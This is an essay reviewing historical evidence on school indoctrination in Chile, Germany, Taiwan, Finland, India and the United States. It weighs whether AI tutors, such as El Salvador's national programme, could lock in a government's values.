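In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's elected socialist president, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. The regime tried to eliminate every source of political opposition, including in the universities. *Chile's Missing Students*, a paper on higher education under the dictatorship, describes how the authorities severely restricted curricula and student life, dismissed staff and students suspected of supporting Allende's government, and arrested, tortured or killed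 some of them.

Restricting a curriculum can shape opinion by omission, and an AI tutor could do the same. If it never explained what trade unions or socialist parties had wanted, fewer of its pupils might see the left as a position they could hold, even if they didn't come to admire the right. An audit that looked only for praise of the government would miss this omission.

The regime also cut access to college, and the enrolment rate fell by 34% between 1974 and 1980. College can expose people to views that their school left out, so a government that purges and shrinks its universities may make its school lessons harder to correct. But figures on dismissals and enrolment do not measure what Chileans came to believe, so they cannot show whether this happened or how long any effect lasted.

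### What changed for German children after 1945

Nazi schooling had a lasting effect on the people who received it, but Germans born in the 1940s were less than half as likely to be committed anti-Semites as those born in the 1930s. Most of the 1940s cohort started school after the war, when almost everything outside the classroom had changed.

The Allies took over the government, ran or licensed the newspapers and other media, and rewrote school curricula. They imprisoned or dismissed hundreds of thousands of people. Anti-Semitism went from official policy to a public taboo. *New Teachers for the New Schools* (1945), a note on a recruitment poster from German History in Documents and Images, reports that nearly 72% of the roughly 39,350 teachers in the Soviet zone had been Nazi party members and that the authorities initially banned them from teaching. The authorities hired 16,000 replacements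 for the first school year and trained them in crash courses.

Textbooks were a problem too, because the Nazis had burned the older ones wherever they found them. *Can the Germans Be Re-educated?* (1945), an American Historical Association pamphlet for American soldiers' discussion groups, mentions that copies had survived in the United States. The Americans could revise these, reprint them and send them back for the lower grades. Without these copies outside the regime's reach, the new schools would have had even less to start with.

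The change was far from complete. Voigtländer and Voth note that by 1948 more than 80% of the civil servants the American military government had dismissed were back in their jobs, and that in 1951 former Nazis made up 94% of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors. Adults were also slow to change their minds. American surveys in 1946 classed almost 40% of Germans as anti-Semitic, and later surveys put the figure at about a third from the early 1950s into the 1970s. Definitions varied between surveys, but the figures are roughly what we would expect if people mostly kept their views and opinion changed mainly as new cohorts replaced old ones.

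People born in the 1930s made up about 17% of the ALLBUS sample. If 9.4% of them and 3.6% of everyone else were committed anti-Semites, the national share would be about 4.6%, and this cohort would account for about a third of them. As its members died, generational replacement would gradually lower the national share to 3.6%, even if no one changed their mind.

The post-war changes came together, so it is harder to say which mattered most. The 2012 paper compares the zones of occupation, where policy differed. Committed anti-Semites made up 6.7% of respondents in the former American zone and 7.6% in the French, but 3.9% in the British and 3.0% in the Soviet. The difference remained after adjusting for votes for anti-Semitic parties and the Nazis between 1890 and March 1933, and it also appeared in towns near the border between the American and British zones. Voigtländer and Voth attribute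 the lower British figure to the British focus on senior Nazis, which Germans thought fairer, while the Americans caused resentment by processing a quarter of the population in their zone. With so few zones, though, any other lasting difference between the regions could produce the same result. West German states have also run their own schools since the war, so children in different zones may not have had the same education.

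The Soviet zone of Germany offers some evidence that indoctrination can be undone without open debate. Its schools soon served another dictatorship, and *Germany's Past Contested* describes how Soviet and American officials fought over the history curriculum in Berlin. Yet surveys after 1989 found East Germans less anti-Semitic than West Germans. Replacing the institutions that taught a value may be enough to weaken it in the next cohort, even if the new institutions allow no more dissent than the old ones.

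### What this implies for lock-in

The German surveys support the fourth condition by showing that what people learn in childhood can last for decades after the lessons and the government that wrote them are gone. Their evidence is mixed on the fifth condition, that the change passes to later generations and resists correction. Post-war cohorts were much less anti-Semitic overall. But in towns where the 1930s cohort contained many extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were still more anti-Semitic than the town's older voting record would predict, perhaps because parents passed on their views.

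Nobody knows what would have happened if the Nazis had stayed in power and taught three generations instead of part of one. Opposition parties, independent newspapers and dissenting teachers might have corrected German schools, but they had already lost their freedom, and the correction came from foreign armies instead. The case is therefore reassuring about how quickly a new cohort can differ once teaching changes, but not about whether a regime that controls the teaching will let it change.

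An AI tutor would make a government's slant easier to remove from schooling, but also easier to keep there. A new government could replace the tutor without retraining tens of thousands of teachers, and children starting school that year would never be taught the old slant. People who had already learned from the old tutor would still carry its effects, possibly for the rest of their lives. But a government that wanted to keep its slant would need to control only a few models, and would no longer depend on teachers, some of whom might quietly depart from the text. If every country used the same few tutors, there might also be no older alternative surviving abroad, as some old textbooks did. German educators drew up rules against indoctrinating pupils after the war, when they were free to do so.

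## Unintended effects of ideological teaching in Taiwan and Finland

Political teaching in China and Nazi Germany moved many pupils in the direction the government wanted, but elsewhere it has had unintended effects. In Taiwan, a history curriculum designed to build a purely Taiwanese identity seems to have strengthened Chinese identity as well. In Pirkkala, a Finnish municipality, schools taught Marxist-Leninist history to eleven-year-olds, many of whom reportedly thought less of socialism by the end of the year. If pupils often react like this, a slanted AI tutor might fail to meet the third condition for lock-in, or might shift pupils' values in a direction its operator didn't intend.

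### Taiwan's 1997 textbooks

For decades, Taiwan's schools taught children that they were Chinese. The Kuomintang, the party that lost the Chinese Civil War and retreated to the island in 1949, ruled Taiwan as a one-party state and hoped to retake the mainland. Taiwan became a multiparty democracy in the early 1990s. The share of people who called themselves Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both, rose from 17% in 1992 to 60% in 2015. Any study of a textbook reform in those years has to separate the reform's effect from this trend.

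In September 1997, pupils starting junior high school, at about 13, received a new textbook series called *Knowing Taiwan*. The old history books had 16 pages on Taiwan and usually used "our country" to mean China. The new history book had 116 pages on Taiwan, took up the whole first year, and used "our country" only for Taiwan.

Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, measured the effect with a regression discontinuity. Children born in September 1984 studied the new books, while those born in August 1984 had started school a year earlier and missed them. The team used answers from 2003 to 2005 to the Taiwan Social Change Survey, a national survey in which adults said whether they considered themselves Taiwanese, Chinese or both. The sample was people born within two years of the cut-off, who were then 18 to 23. Fewer than 4% called themselves only Chinese, so the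 study mostly measures movement from "both" to "Taiwanese".

Among people who had used the old books, 61% called themselves only Taiwanese. The new books raised this by about 18 percentage points. Since only the other 39% could be persuaded, the persuasion rate is 46%, compared with a median of 8% for China's politics textbooks. This comparison makes the Taiwanese books look more persuasive than it should, because it sets a single outcome against the median for many questions.

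The effect was about 31 points among pupils who went on to the academic track and close to zero among vocational pupils. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because academic pupils had memorised more of the text for the senior high school entrance exam. That explanation fits the larger effects on humanities students in China.

The effect was also larger in places where fewer people already identified as Taiwanese. In Germany, by contrast, Nazi indoctrination worked best in towns that were already anti-Semitic. Chen and colleagues explain the Taiwanese result by arguing that new information moves people most when their existing belief is weak. The new books probably narrowed the differences between places, whereas Nazi schooling had widened them.

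The new books did not increase support for Taiwanese independence or the parties that favour it. But many Taiwanese fear that declaring independence would start a war with China. On a survey question that assumed no war would follow, the share who strongly agreed with independence rose by about 13 points, from a base of 13%. The books seem to have changed how people saw themselves, but fear of war seems to have limited the effect on the policies they supported.

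By the time these people were 24 to 33, the gap had closed. Those who had studied *Knowing Taiwan* kept their Taiwanese identity, and the readers of the old books caught up as the rest of society came to identify more as Taiwanese. The new textbooks therefore gave one cohort, by about the age of 20, an identity that older pupils reached by about 30 without them. This suggests that lessons that follow a social trend may make little difference in the end, even if nobody forgets them. The study offers no evidence on lessons that go against the trend, which would be a harder test of the fourth condition.

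### The 2006 curriculum and the rise of dual identity

The Democratic Progressive Party, which favours an independent Taiwan, won the presidency in 2000, and its government rewrote the senior high school history curriculum. A first draft appeared in 2003, but historians argued over it so fiercely that the new curriculum took effect only in September 2006. Taiwan had previously taken up four of the nineteen chapters in the volume *National History*. The new curriculum gave Taiwan the entire first semester and taught China in the second, as the history of a foreign country. Phrases such as "our nation" fell from 35 appearances to 2, both about Taiwan. The new guidelines also added the explicit aim of helping students understand their Taiwanese roots.

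Only the regular academic track switched to this curriculum, while vocational students kept the old structure until 2011. Hong and Lyu's *Not Always a Panacea* therefore uses difference-in-differences to compare students who started senior high school in 2006–2009 with those who started in 2000–2005, with vocational students as the comparison group.

Their main survey, from 2013, asked people to rate how Taiwanese and how Chinese they felt, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone could therefore give a 9 to both, which would not show up in a question about which identity is stronger. Students who had studied the new curriculum rated themselves as more Taiwanese, as the government had hoped, but also as more Chinese. Hong and Lyu call this a backlash, although the students had accepted what the curriculum taught about Taiwan without giving up the identity it was supposed to replace.

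Hong and Lyu found mainly that the same people felt both more Taiwanese and more Chinese. They had tested whether the averages hid a split, with some students becoming more Taiwanese while others reacted against the lessons and became more Chinese. In other surveys, the new curriculum also made people more likely to choose "both" when asked to pick a category.

### How the lessons may have led students to look further

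The first step in Hong and Lyu's explanation is that students who had seldom thought about national identity came to think it mattered after spending a semester on a course built around it. In the 2013 survey, students who had taken the new curriculum were more likely to call national identity important.

A student who cares about a question has a reason to learn more about it, including outside school. In a separate survey of media use, Hong and Lyu found that these students were more likely to follow information about both Taiwan and China. They were also more likely to say that the next generation should learn about events from both histories. These events included the 228 Incident, in which Kuomintang troops killed thousands of people in Taiwan in 1947, and China's victory over Japan in 1945.

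As students learned more about both sides, they came to identify with both, and their politics became more moderate. Two independent surveys found milder attitudes towards the conflict with the mainland. Weaker evidence suggests that the students were more likely to vote for centrist candidates or not to vote at all.

The geographical pattern fits this account quite well. The new curriculum did more to raise Taiwanese identity in cities where pro-Chinese politics dominated, and more to raise Chinese identity in pro-Taiwanese cities. Students seem to have moved towards whichever identity they had encountered less in their surroundings. Parents' ethnicity and ideology made no clear difference. This is a little surprising, since economic theory predicts that parents who dislike a school's message will work harder to pass on their own.

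Hong and Lyu also looked for simpler explanations. Teaching methods had not changed much, and neither had students' later education or earnings. If studying more history made people identify with everything they read about, the students should have felt more Asian too, but they did not.

The evidence shows that each step happened but doesn't establish that one caused the next. People who already feel both Taiwanese and Chinese have good reason to follow news about both places, so the identity could have come before the search. The new textbooks also covered about as many topics in Chinese history as the old ones, so some of what students knew about China may have come from the lessons rather than from anything they looked up.

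### Small samples and a disputed cut-off

Hong and Lyu's main result comes from a sample of 327 people, of whom only 59 had studied the new curriculum. A few unusual respondents could shift the average in a group that size. But the estimates held up when Hong and Lyu changed the range of cohorts, and in a shuffling test like the one used on China's reform. A second set of surveys, with 449 people, gave similar results for political attitudes.

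The 1997 study has the same problem. Hong and Lyu note that a typical national survey in Taiwan includes only about 35 people from each school year, so Chen and colleagues' four cohorts probably come to a few hundred people. The range of error around their 18-point estimate runs from about 2 to 34 points. The estimate also depends partly on people born between March and May 1984, an unusually small share of whom called themselves only Taiwanese. Without them, it falls to 13 points, which would make the persuasion rate about 33%.

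Hong and Lyu make a more serious criticism about the bandwidth, which is how far from the cut-off date someone can be born and still count. A narrow bandwidth leaves very few people to compare, but widening it brings in people who differ more in age and experience. They report that the 1997 effect changes sign when they use the bandwidth recommended by a statistical formula for balancing these two problems. That would mean *Knowing Taiwan* made pupils less likely to call themselves only Taiwanese.

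Chen and colleagues had varied the bandwidth themselves, from 24 months on each side of the cut-off down to 12, and the estimate barely changed. The reversal therefore probably comes from using a window shorter than a year, or from giving extra weight to people born very close to the cut-off. Such a window contains so few people that a reversal is weak evidence that the books backfired, but it does make the 18-point figure look fragile. Other comparisons support a real effect. Only four of the 384 false reform dates that Chen and colleagues tried gave a larger estimate than the true date, and the last cohort with the old books and the first with the new ones differ by roughly 10% in a plain comparison. Taken together, these results make the direction of the 1997 result more believable than its size.

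Both results could be right, because the two reforms reached students in different situations. Everyone in Hong and Lyu's main sample had started junior high school in 1997 or later, so many had studied Taiwan's history as a separate subject before they reached senior high. They therefore had less to learn about being Taiwanese from the 2006 curriculum than the 1997 cohort had learned from *Knowing Taiwan*. An AI tutor that repeated one message every year might similarly have less effect with repetition, and might also make pupils curious about what it left out.

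### Marxist history in a Finnish municipality

Psychologists at the University of Tampere designed the Pirkkala experiment, which began in 1973 with funding from Finland's National Board of Education. They planned to run it for five years, but a public scandal ended it after two. Its best-known material was a history handout for fifth-graders that drew heavily on a Soviet textbook. The handout accused Finland's leaders of having been close to Nazi Germany in the 1930s but left out the Soviet Union's own 1939 pact with Germany.

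In *Kartta vinossa 1970-luvun miinakentällä*, Seuri reviews the historian Jari Leskinen's book on the experiment. Leskinen writes that one-sided criticism of capitalism ran through lessons in five subjects. Seuri finds it credible that the organisers judged success less by what children had learned than by whether their view of the world was changing the way the organisers wanted. But Seuri also warns that the book takes one side in the original dispute, and that a foundation that had opposed communism during the Cold War helped fund the research. In *Puhdasta ideologista aivopesua*, Rautiainen (2016) likewise thinks that Leskinen makes the organisers look far more single-minded than they were.

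Half a century later, the economists Jaakko Meriläinen and Matti Mitrunen studied the pupils' adult lives. Rantala (2025) describes and criticises their working paper, *Communism in the Classroom*, in *Taloustieteilijät arvioivat marxilaisen koulukokeilun vaikutuksia*. As adults, the former pupils earned about 10% less than a comparison group taught from an ordinary history textbook. They more often went into lower-paid, socially oriented work such as teaching and care. A follow-up survey gave tentative evidence that they were less satisfied with their jobs and more critical of the market economy.

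The experiment involved 221 pupils, according to *The Long Shadow of Communist Indoctrination* (2025), an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, an American group that campaigns for free markets. The economists' data covered taxable income, months worked, occupation, education and cognitive ability. Neither education nor intelligence explained the difference in income, so career choice is the most likely explanation. The explanation was partly different in Poland, where *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School* (Costa-Font, García-Hombrados and Nicińska, 2020) found that pupils benefited in both education and work after the country reduced Marxist-Leninist teaching in 1954.

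Meriläinen and Mitrunen attribute the difference to the history lessons, arguing that Pirkkala was politically and economically similar to the rest of Finland and that the schools had not hired special teachers for the experiment. Rantala doubts that a few hours of history a week could change people's careers. In international studies, adults say that school history had little influence on their thinking, and young people seem to absorb more history from home and popular culture. Rantala suggests that the teachers had more influence than the history lessons. Ordinary class teachers taught the fifth-graders nearly everything, and many children of that age look up to their teacher. A teacher who believed in the project's goals would probably have brought them into other subjects too.

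If Rantala is right, the influence came from an admired adult rather than from the text, which makes the case less relevant to AI tutors. A tutor that a child talks to every day might come to have a similar influence, but nobody could establish this from Pirkkala. The study also has only one treated municipality, so anything else that happened to the children there, including being at the centre of a national scandal, would look like an effect of the lessons.

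The pupils' opinions at the time seem to suggest the opposite. Jacobs's blog post *Teaching kids to serve the collective undercuts ambition, achievement* relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about tests given to the children at the start and end of the school year. One question asked why the Soviet Union had no unemployment, and the approved answer was long-term planning of industry and business. By the end of the year, many children had a more negative opinion of socialism than before. This account is second-hand and gives no figures or comparison group. For the 1974–75 pupils, the year also ended after the scandal broke, so they may have picked up their new opinion from the adults around them.

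If both findings are correct, children came to dislike socialism by name but absorbed some of its morality, such as the idea that useful work matters more than well-paid work. An opinion survey at the end of the school year would have suggested that the teaching had failed, and its effect would have appeared decades later in people's choice of jobs. Anyone testing whether an AI tutor changes values would need to look at what pupils choose as well as what they say they support.

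### Why pupils resist or look elsewhere

Taiwan's experience in 1997 suggests that pupils do not necessarily resist a lesson when they can see its purpose. The four main newspapers printed 341 articles about *Knowing Taiwan* between June and August that year, so few families can have missed the politics, yet identity probably still shifted in the direction the books promoted. In Pirkkala the intent was just as plain, but the material was also bad. Rantala mentions smudged text, complaints from pupils and experts who judged the handout poor as teaching. The children may have been reacting to its quality as much as to its purpose.

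An AI tutor would remove both warning signs, since it would write fluently whatever its slant. Researchers have begun to use chatbots to test whether hidden persuasion works better than open persuasion. A visible slant is also easier for adults to challenge. The Pirkkala experiment ended because Kullervo Rainio, a conservative MP and professor of social psychology, raised it in parliament in spring 1975. Rautiainen recounts that the education minister disowned it and the organisations involved began blaming one another. Critics could point to a printed handout, whereas with an AI tutor they would first have to collect and compare its answers.

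Rival sources probably mattered most in Taiwan. Students who became interested through the 2006 curriculum could turn to media that the education ministry did not write, which hardly any child in Nazi Germany could do. A pupil with an AI tutor will often ask the same tutor their next question. If the tutor gives the other side's best case, the pupil finds in seconds what once took an afternoon, and the process that Hong and Lyu describe could become much stronger. If the second answer has the same slant as the first, the pupil will not find a different view.

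Taiwanese students moved towards the identity that their city played down. An AI tutor that mirrored students' views would interfere with this process, even if it had no slant of its own, because it would tend to confirm the identity they already had.

The evidence on age is harder to interpret. The Pirkkala pupils in Finland were about 11, Taiwan's junior high pupils about 13 and its senior high students 15 or 16. The Pirkkala pupils did not come to like socialism, as they should have if younger children were simply easier to persuade. But looking for other views takes skill and some independence, which a sixteen-year-old is more likely to have than a seven-year-old. AI tutors can reach children much younger than sixteen, whose parents are best placed to notice a slant. An operator could let parents read a young child's conversations with the tutor. The same access might do harm at sixteen,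 because a student who wanted to ask about a view unwelcome at home would know that their parents could read the question.

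## Gender-equality classes in India and trials of civic education

In the Indian state of Haryana, researchers chose schools at random to hold classes meant to change pupils' values, whereas those who studied the reforms in Taiwan and Finland had no say in who received the new lessons. The Haryana researchers surveyed about 14,000 pupils over several years. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, found that the classes increased pupils' support for gender equality and that most of the change remained two years after the classes ended. This is unusually direct evidence for the third and fourth conditions for lock-in, that teaching changes what pupils value and that the change lasts. Trials of civic education in the United States have had more mixed results.

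### What the Haryana classes contained

Haryana had 120 boys for every 100 girls aged six or under, the most skewed ratio of any Indian state, which reflects the widespread abortion of female foetuses. The state government wanted to weaken the norms behind this ratio, so it let Breakthrough, a human rights organisation, teach classes on gender equality during the school day. Of 314 government secondary schools, 150 held the classes and 164 served as the comparison group. Pupils were about 12 when first surveyed, before the classes began.

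Each pupil had 27 sessions of 45 minutes, about 20 hours in total, held roughly every three weeks from April 2014 to October 2016. Breakthrough hired 15 facilitators, partly for their lively teaching style. Thirteen were men. The job involved travelling between schools, and women were hard to hire because of the restrictions on their movement that the programme opposed.

In one session, pupils split into groups and listed which chores men and women did in their homes. When it became clear that women did most of them, the facilitator asked why, and whether that was fair. The class also discussed why women cook at home while men cook in restaurants, where the work has more status. Other sessions covered girls' education, women's jobs and harassment. A few taught skills such as public speaking or persuading one's parents to allow a later marriage.

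The facilitators openly argued for equality, appealing to human rights and to practical benefits such as better outcomes for the children of educated mothers. Parents could keep their child out of the surveys but had no formal way to opt out of the classes, which raises the question of when teaching a shared value becomes indoctrination.

### How far attitudes and behaviour moved

Dhar and colleagues measured attitudes with 17 questions, such as whether women should work outside the home and whether a man should have the final word in his household. The table shows the difference between pupils in the two groups of schools.

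| Outcome | About 3½ months after the classes ended | About two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Support for gender equality, all pupils | +0.18 SD | +0.16 SD |
| Boys only | +0.20 SD | +0.22 SD |
| Girls only | +0.16 SD | +0.11 SD |
| Gender-equal behaviour, as pupils reported it | +0.20 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Girls' educational and career aspirations | No clear change | No clear change |
| Girls who applied for a college scholarship | – | +3.1 points (from 41%) |
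| Pupils who signed a petition against dowry | – | +1.2 points (from 15%) |

In the comparison schools, 35.4% of answers went against gender equality, versus 29.9% in the schools with classes. Dividing the 5.5-point difference by 35.4% gives a persuasion rate of 15.5%. The team rounds this to 16% and reports it as the share of regressive attitudes that the classes converted. This rate is about twice the median for China's politics textbooks, even though the classes took only about 20 hours.

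In an appendix, Dhar and colleagues report results for individual questions, which show that the classes mainly changed opinions on the topics they covered. The share of boys who agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home rose by 19 percentage points, and the share of girls by 8. Attitudes to having sons or daughters hardly changed. The facilitators said little about having children, partly because the government had asked them not to discuss sexual activity.

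Pupils with conservative parents changed their attitudes about as much as pupils with progressive parents. The classes therefore helped children move away from what they had learned at home, which is the opposite of entrenchment. The classes may also have made answers slightly more alike, because they promoted equality and about two-thirds of answers in the comparison schools already favoured it.

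Boys changed their reported behaviour more than girls did. They said they did more cooking, cleaning and washing, and they were 11 percentage points less likely to say they discouraged a sister from attending a distant college. Girls did not report doing fewer chores. Dhar and colleagues point out that a boy can decide to help, whereas a girl who wants to do less needs her family to agree. If an AI tutor changed a girl's values, she would face the same obstacle in acting on them.

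Attitudes in the comparison schools also became more progressive, by 0.33 SD between the two later surveys. Growing older, or wider social change, therefore shifted pupils' attitudes about twice as much in two years as the classes had. In Taiwan, people who had used the old textbooks eventually caught up with those who had used the new ones, but the comparison pupils in Haryana had barely begun to catch up after two years.

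### Whether pupils gave the answer they thought was expected

After two and a half years of these classes, pupils knew which answers would please an interviewer. Dhar and colleagues had prepared for this by asking pupils 13 questions from the Marlowe–Crowne scale in the first survey. The questions are about virtues that hardly anyone has, such as never feeling irritated when others ask for favours. A pupil who claims many of these probably cares a lot about making a good impression.

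The classes raised support for equality by 0.19 SD even among pupils with lower scores on this scale. If the classes had only taught pupils what to say, the effect should have been concentrated among high scorers. High scorers gave more progressive answers in both groups of schools, which suggests that the scale did measure a wish for approval.

However, the check measured only a general wish for approval, at about age 12, before the classes began. A pupil who cared little about approval could still have learned what educated people are supposed to say about women's work and repeated it without much conviction.

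Two years later, girls in the schools with classes also reported more sexual harassment. Dhar and colleagues suspect that the classes had taught the girls to recognise it, but they cannot rule out a real increase, because the programme encouraged boys and girls to mix. As with the Japanese students who rated their own programming skills, teaching may have changed how the girls understood the question.

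The team therefore added two tests that required pupils to do something. Girls received a college scholarship application to fill in and post. The classes raised the application rate by 3.1 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.07 and rose to 0.13 with different control variables. Boys and girls could also phone a free number to sign a petition against dowry, the payments a bride's family makes when she marries. They knew that the local newspaper would print their names. The 1.2-point increase in the signing rate could easily be due to chance.

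Fewer pupils signed than their survey answers would lead us to expect. If signing had risen in line with stated attitudes, the increase would have been about 6 points, which is outside the range of error around the estimate. Some pupils may have been insincere in the survey, and others may have opposed dowry but not wanted their relatives to see their names in the paper.

### What remained by the age of 20

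The researchers surveyed the participants again at about age 20. UC Irvine's *Reshaping Gender Attitudes in India through Schools* (2023), an announcement of a talk by Jayachandran on the results, reports no effect on how long the women stayed in education, whether they had jobs or when they married, though the women reported more personal autonomy. Many people have not settled into work or marriage by 20, so effects could still appear later.

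According to that announcement, the effect on attitudes persisted only among men. The abstract of a Tel Aviv University seminar, also called *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools*, describes the effect as still present but weaker. The two accounts are compatible, because the average effect would shrink if it lasted only among men.

The classes also affected relatives who never attended them. Participants' younger siblings, and the fathers of boys who took part, had more progressive attitudes than the same relatives of pupils in the comparison schools. This is relevant to the fifth condition for lock-in, which concerns whether values spread beyond the people who were taught. An AI tutor might influence a household through one child, but evidence about siblings and fathers cannot show what participants will teach their own children.

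### Knowledge of rights without more support for them

Civics courses usually explain how government works, in the hope that pupils who understand it will take part and respect other people's rights. *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States* (Langton and Jennings, 1968) gave an early reason to doubt this. It used a national sample to study how civics courses affected young Americans' political outlook. *Civic Education and the Development of Participatory Norms* reports that the study found little, if any, increase in civic engagement or political participation. The study was observational, however, so students who took civics may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

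In *Does Knowledge of Constitutional Principles Increase Support for Civil Liberties?*, Green, Aronow and colleagues (2011) ran the first large randomised test of that question. They assigned 59 classes in 10 American high schools, with about 1,200 students, either to ordinary civics or to civics with 21 extra lessons on the Bill of Rights, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedoms such as speech. The extra lessons used court cases and current events, encouraged discussion, and took about six weeks to teach.

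Shortly after the course, students who had taken the extra lessons answered 1.2 more questions correctly out of 15, a gain of about 0.49 standard deviations. A year later they were still ahead by about 0.8 questions out of 18. After two years the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Support for civil liberties did not rise in any of the three surveys. The estimate from the first survey was slightly negative, and its margin of error excludes a gain of more than about 0.04 SD. That survey had only three questions on the topic, and students' answers were not very consistent across them. This noise makes a small effect harder to detect, but a change as large as the one in Haryana would probably still have shown up.

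Yet students who knew more about civil liberties did support them more (the correlation in the first survey was 0.30), as surveys had found for decades. The trial suggests that the knowledge did not cause the support. Some other factor, such as reasoning skills or contact with a wider range of people, may increase both. Students can also learn that the Constitution protects speech they hate without coming to favor that protection.

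The Haryana classes and the Bill of Rights lessons both used class discussion and had a similar number of sessions, so these features alone cannot explain why only the Haryana classes changed values. But the Haryana classes ran for two and a half years, and the facilitators told pupils which view they thought was right. The American lessons mostly explained what the law protects. The pupils, countries and survey questions also differed, and neither trial varied these features separately.

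China's textbooks changed opinions largely by describing how government works, but this may not contradict the American result. Some of those opinions were beliefs about facts, such as whether officials take bribes, which a textbook can change by supplying new claims. Whether an unpopular group should be free to hold a rally is more a question of values, and new information may not settle it. A tutor with a factual slant may therefore change pupils' beliefs about their country sooner than their values.

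### Voting after a school built around citizenship

Democracy Prep is an American network of charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. Its first school opened in Harlem, New York, in 2006. Pupils visit legislators, attend public meetings and testify before official bodies. On election days they stand on busy street corners in T-shirts that read "I Can't Vote, but You Can!" In their final year, pupils each design and carry out a project on a social problem.

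The network offers places by lottery when it has too many applicants. *Can Charter Schools Boost Civic Participation?* (Gill, Whitesell and colleagues, 2020) uses these lotteries to estimate the network's effect on voting. The team matched 1,060 applicants who were old enough to vote in 2016 with voter records, as described in Education Next's *A Life Lesson In Civics*, so the study did not depend on what former pupils said about themselves. But Democracy Prep funded the study, through a federal grant.

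An offer of a place through the lottery raised both registration and voting by about 6 percentage points, though the result for registration narrowly missed statistical significance. Many pupils with an offer went elsewhere, and some without one got in later, so an offer raised enrolment by only 25 points. Dividing 6 by 0.25 suggests that attending the school raised voting by about 24 points, more than doubling the rate the team would otherwise have expected.

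An estimate that large from so few pupils is uncertain. To account for this, the researchers had decided in advance to combine their result with those of 29 earlier studies, whose reported effects they assumed were twice the true size. Their adjusted estimates were 16 points for registration and 12 for voting. They estimated a 98% probability that the school had increased voting at all.

The lottery cannot show which part of the school caused the effect. *Why Does Education Increase Voting?*, a study of charter schools in Boston, also found a 6-point rise in voting, from 36%, although only among girls. It attributes the rise to noncognitive skills such as self-control and persistence. Some of Democracy Prep's effect may likewise come from good schooling in general rather than from lessons in citizenship.

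Voter records also can't show whether former pupils came to share particular values, since two people who both started voting might support opposite parties. A tutor that encouraged every pupil to vote might therefore make their habits more alike without changing their political disagreements, and new voters could even help a society change course.

### Which effects are largest

Other trials also show that knowledge, behaviour and values do not always change together. *Citizenship Education for Political Engagement* (Donbavand and Hoskins, 2021) screened 2,620 articles and found only 25 controlled trials of whether citizenship education increases political engagement. Some of these trials compared existing classes rather than assigning them at random. Donbavand and Hoskins thought the evidence was too thin to calculate an average effect. They found support for participatory methods, teacher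 training and whole-school programmes, but doubted that knowledge alone changes behaviour.

Jerome, Hyder and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic literature review of research examining the impact of citizenship education*, reviewed 109 articles and were more optimistic about all three outcomes. They wanted to give teachers practical suggestions, so they included many kinds of study and did not formally grade their rigour. They also summarise a 2014 review by Manning and Edwards, who found only nine studies that measured what people did rather than what they said they intended to do. These gave no evidence that civic education raised voter registration or turnout, but some programmes increased activities such as signing petitions and joining debates. The Democracy Prep result came later and is more encouraging about voting.

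Knowledge seems to change most easily. Six weeks of lessons on the Bill of Rights raised it by half a standard deviation, though the gain had faded within two years. Behaviour can change substantially when a school has pupils practise it, as Democracy Prep does, but the Haryana classes had only a small effect on actions that researchers could observe. Values are the least predictable. The Bill of Rights lessons left them unchanged, but the Haryana classes produced a shift that was smaller than the American gain in knowledge and lasted much better.

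For lock-in, a small lasting change in values matters more than a large temporary gain in knowledge. Civics test scores would not reveal such a change, because an AI tutor could affect either pupils' scores or their values without affecting the other.

### What discussion, openness and repetition add

A tutor could run much of the session on chores with a single child, asking who cooks and cleans at home and whether the arrangement is fair. But a pupil in a class also hears about other families and learns what classmates think. In Haryana, boys who took the classes became more likely to believe that their community accepted women's employment, while girls changed their own views without coming to think that others agreed. What people believe their neighbours accept can affect whether they act on a value. A tutor could quote a survey of the village, but the pupil would not see classmates change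 their minds.

Jerome and colleagues report research that also suggests the audience matters. In it, online learning had more effect when students posted their own contributions and other people replied. An AI tutor always replies, but we don't know whether its replies have the same effect as replies from people whose respect a pupil wants.

Researchers say a class has an "open classroom climate" when the teacher welcomes different opinions and pupils feel able to express them. Pupils who describe their classes this way tend to know more about politics and take part in it more. However, pupils who already like politics tend to rate their classes as more open, and the association is weaker in studies that follow pupils over time than in those that survey them once. Openness may therefore help less than the simple correlations suggest.

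An AI tutor could provide part of this climate. It can invite a shy pupil to defend an unpopular opinion without an audience and present several answers to the same question. But it cannot provide a classmate who sincerely disagrees and whom the pupil will see again the next day. If the tutor echoes the pupil's views, their discussions may feel open while containing hardly any disagreement.

Someone also has to lead the discussion well. J-PAL's *Reshaping adolescents' gender attitudes by encouraging students to discuss gender equality* reports that, as of 2025, more than 6,250 schools in Punjab were using the Haryana curriculum, and that Odisha planned to introduce it in 23,000. Punjab planned to have its regular social studies and moral science teachers give the lessons, rather than specially hired facilitators. The trial did not test lessons given by regular teachers, and it provides even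 less evidence about lessons given by an AI tutor.

Repetition might be the easiest thing for an AI tutor to add. The Haryana facilitators met each class about once every three weeks, whereas a tutor could return to the same question every day for ten years. More repetition might strengthen the effect or bore the pupil. Dhar and colleagues suggest that boys' attitudes lasted better than girls' because boys had more freedom to act on them, and acting on a belief may reinforce it. If so, a tutor that only talked about a value might have less lasting influence than one that gave pupils a way to act on it at home, such as cooking dinner.

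## El Salvador's national AI tutoring programme

In December 2025 the government of El Salvador agreed with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to bring an AI tutor to every public school in the country. Teachers and printed books taught pupils in China, Germany, Taiwan and India, but in El Salvador a language model does part of the teaching. The programme is therefore directly relevant to the first condition for lock-in, that pupils use the tutors enough to matter. It offers no evidence yet on the third, because the published results cover reading, maths and science, not pupils' values.

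### From ten schools to more than 1,000

The reform began before the agreement with xAI. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) reports that it started with ten schools in 2024. A pilot in 171 public schools followed, which lasted just over a year according to Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026). Pupils in the pilot still had ordinary lessons. The tutor set them exercises, answered questions, repeated explanations and adjusted the work to their level.

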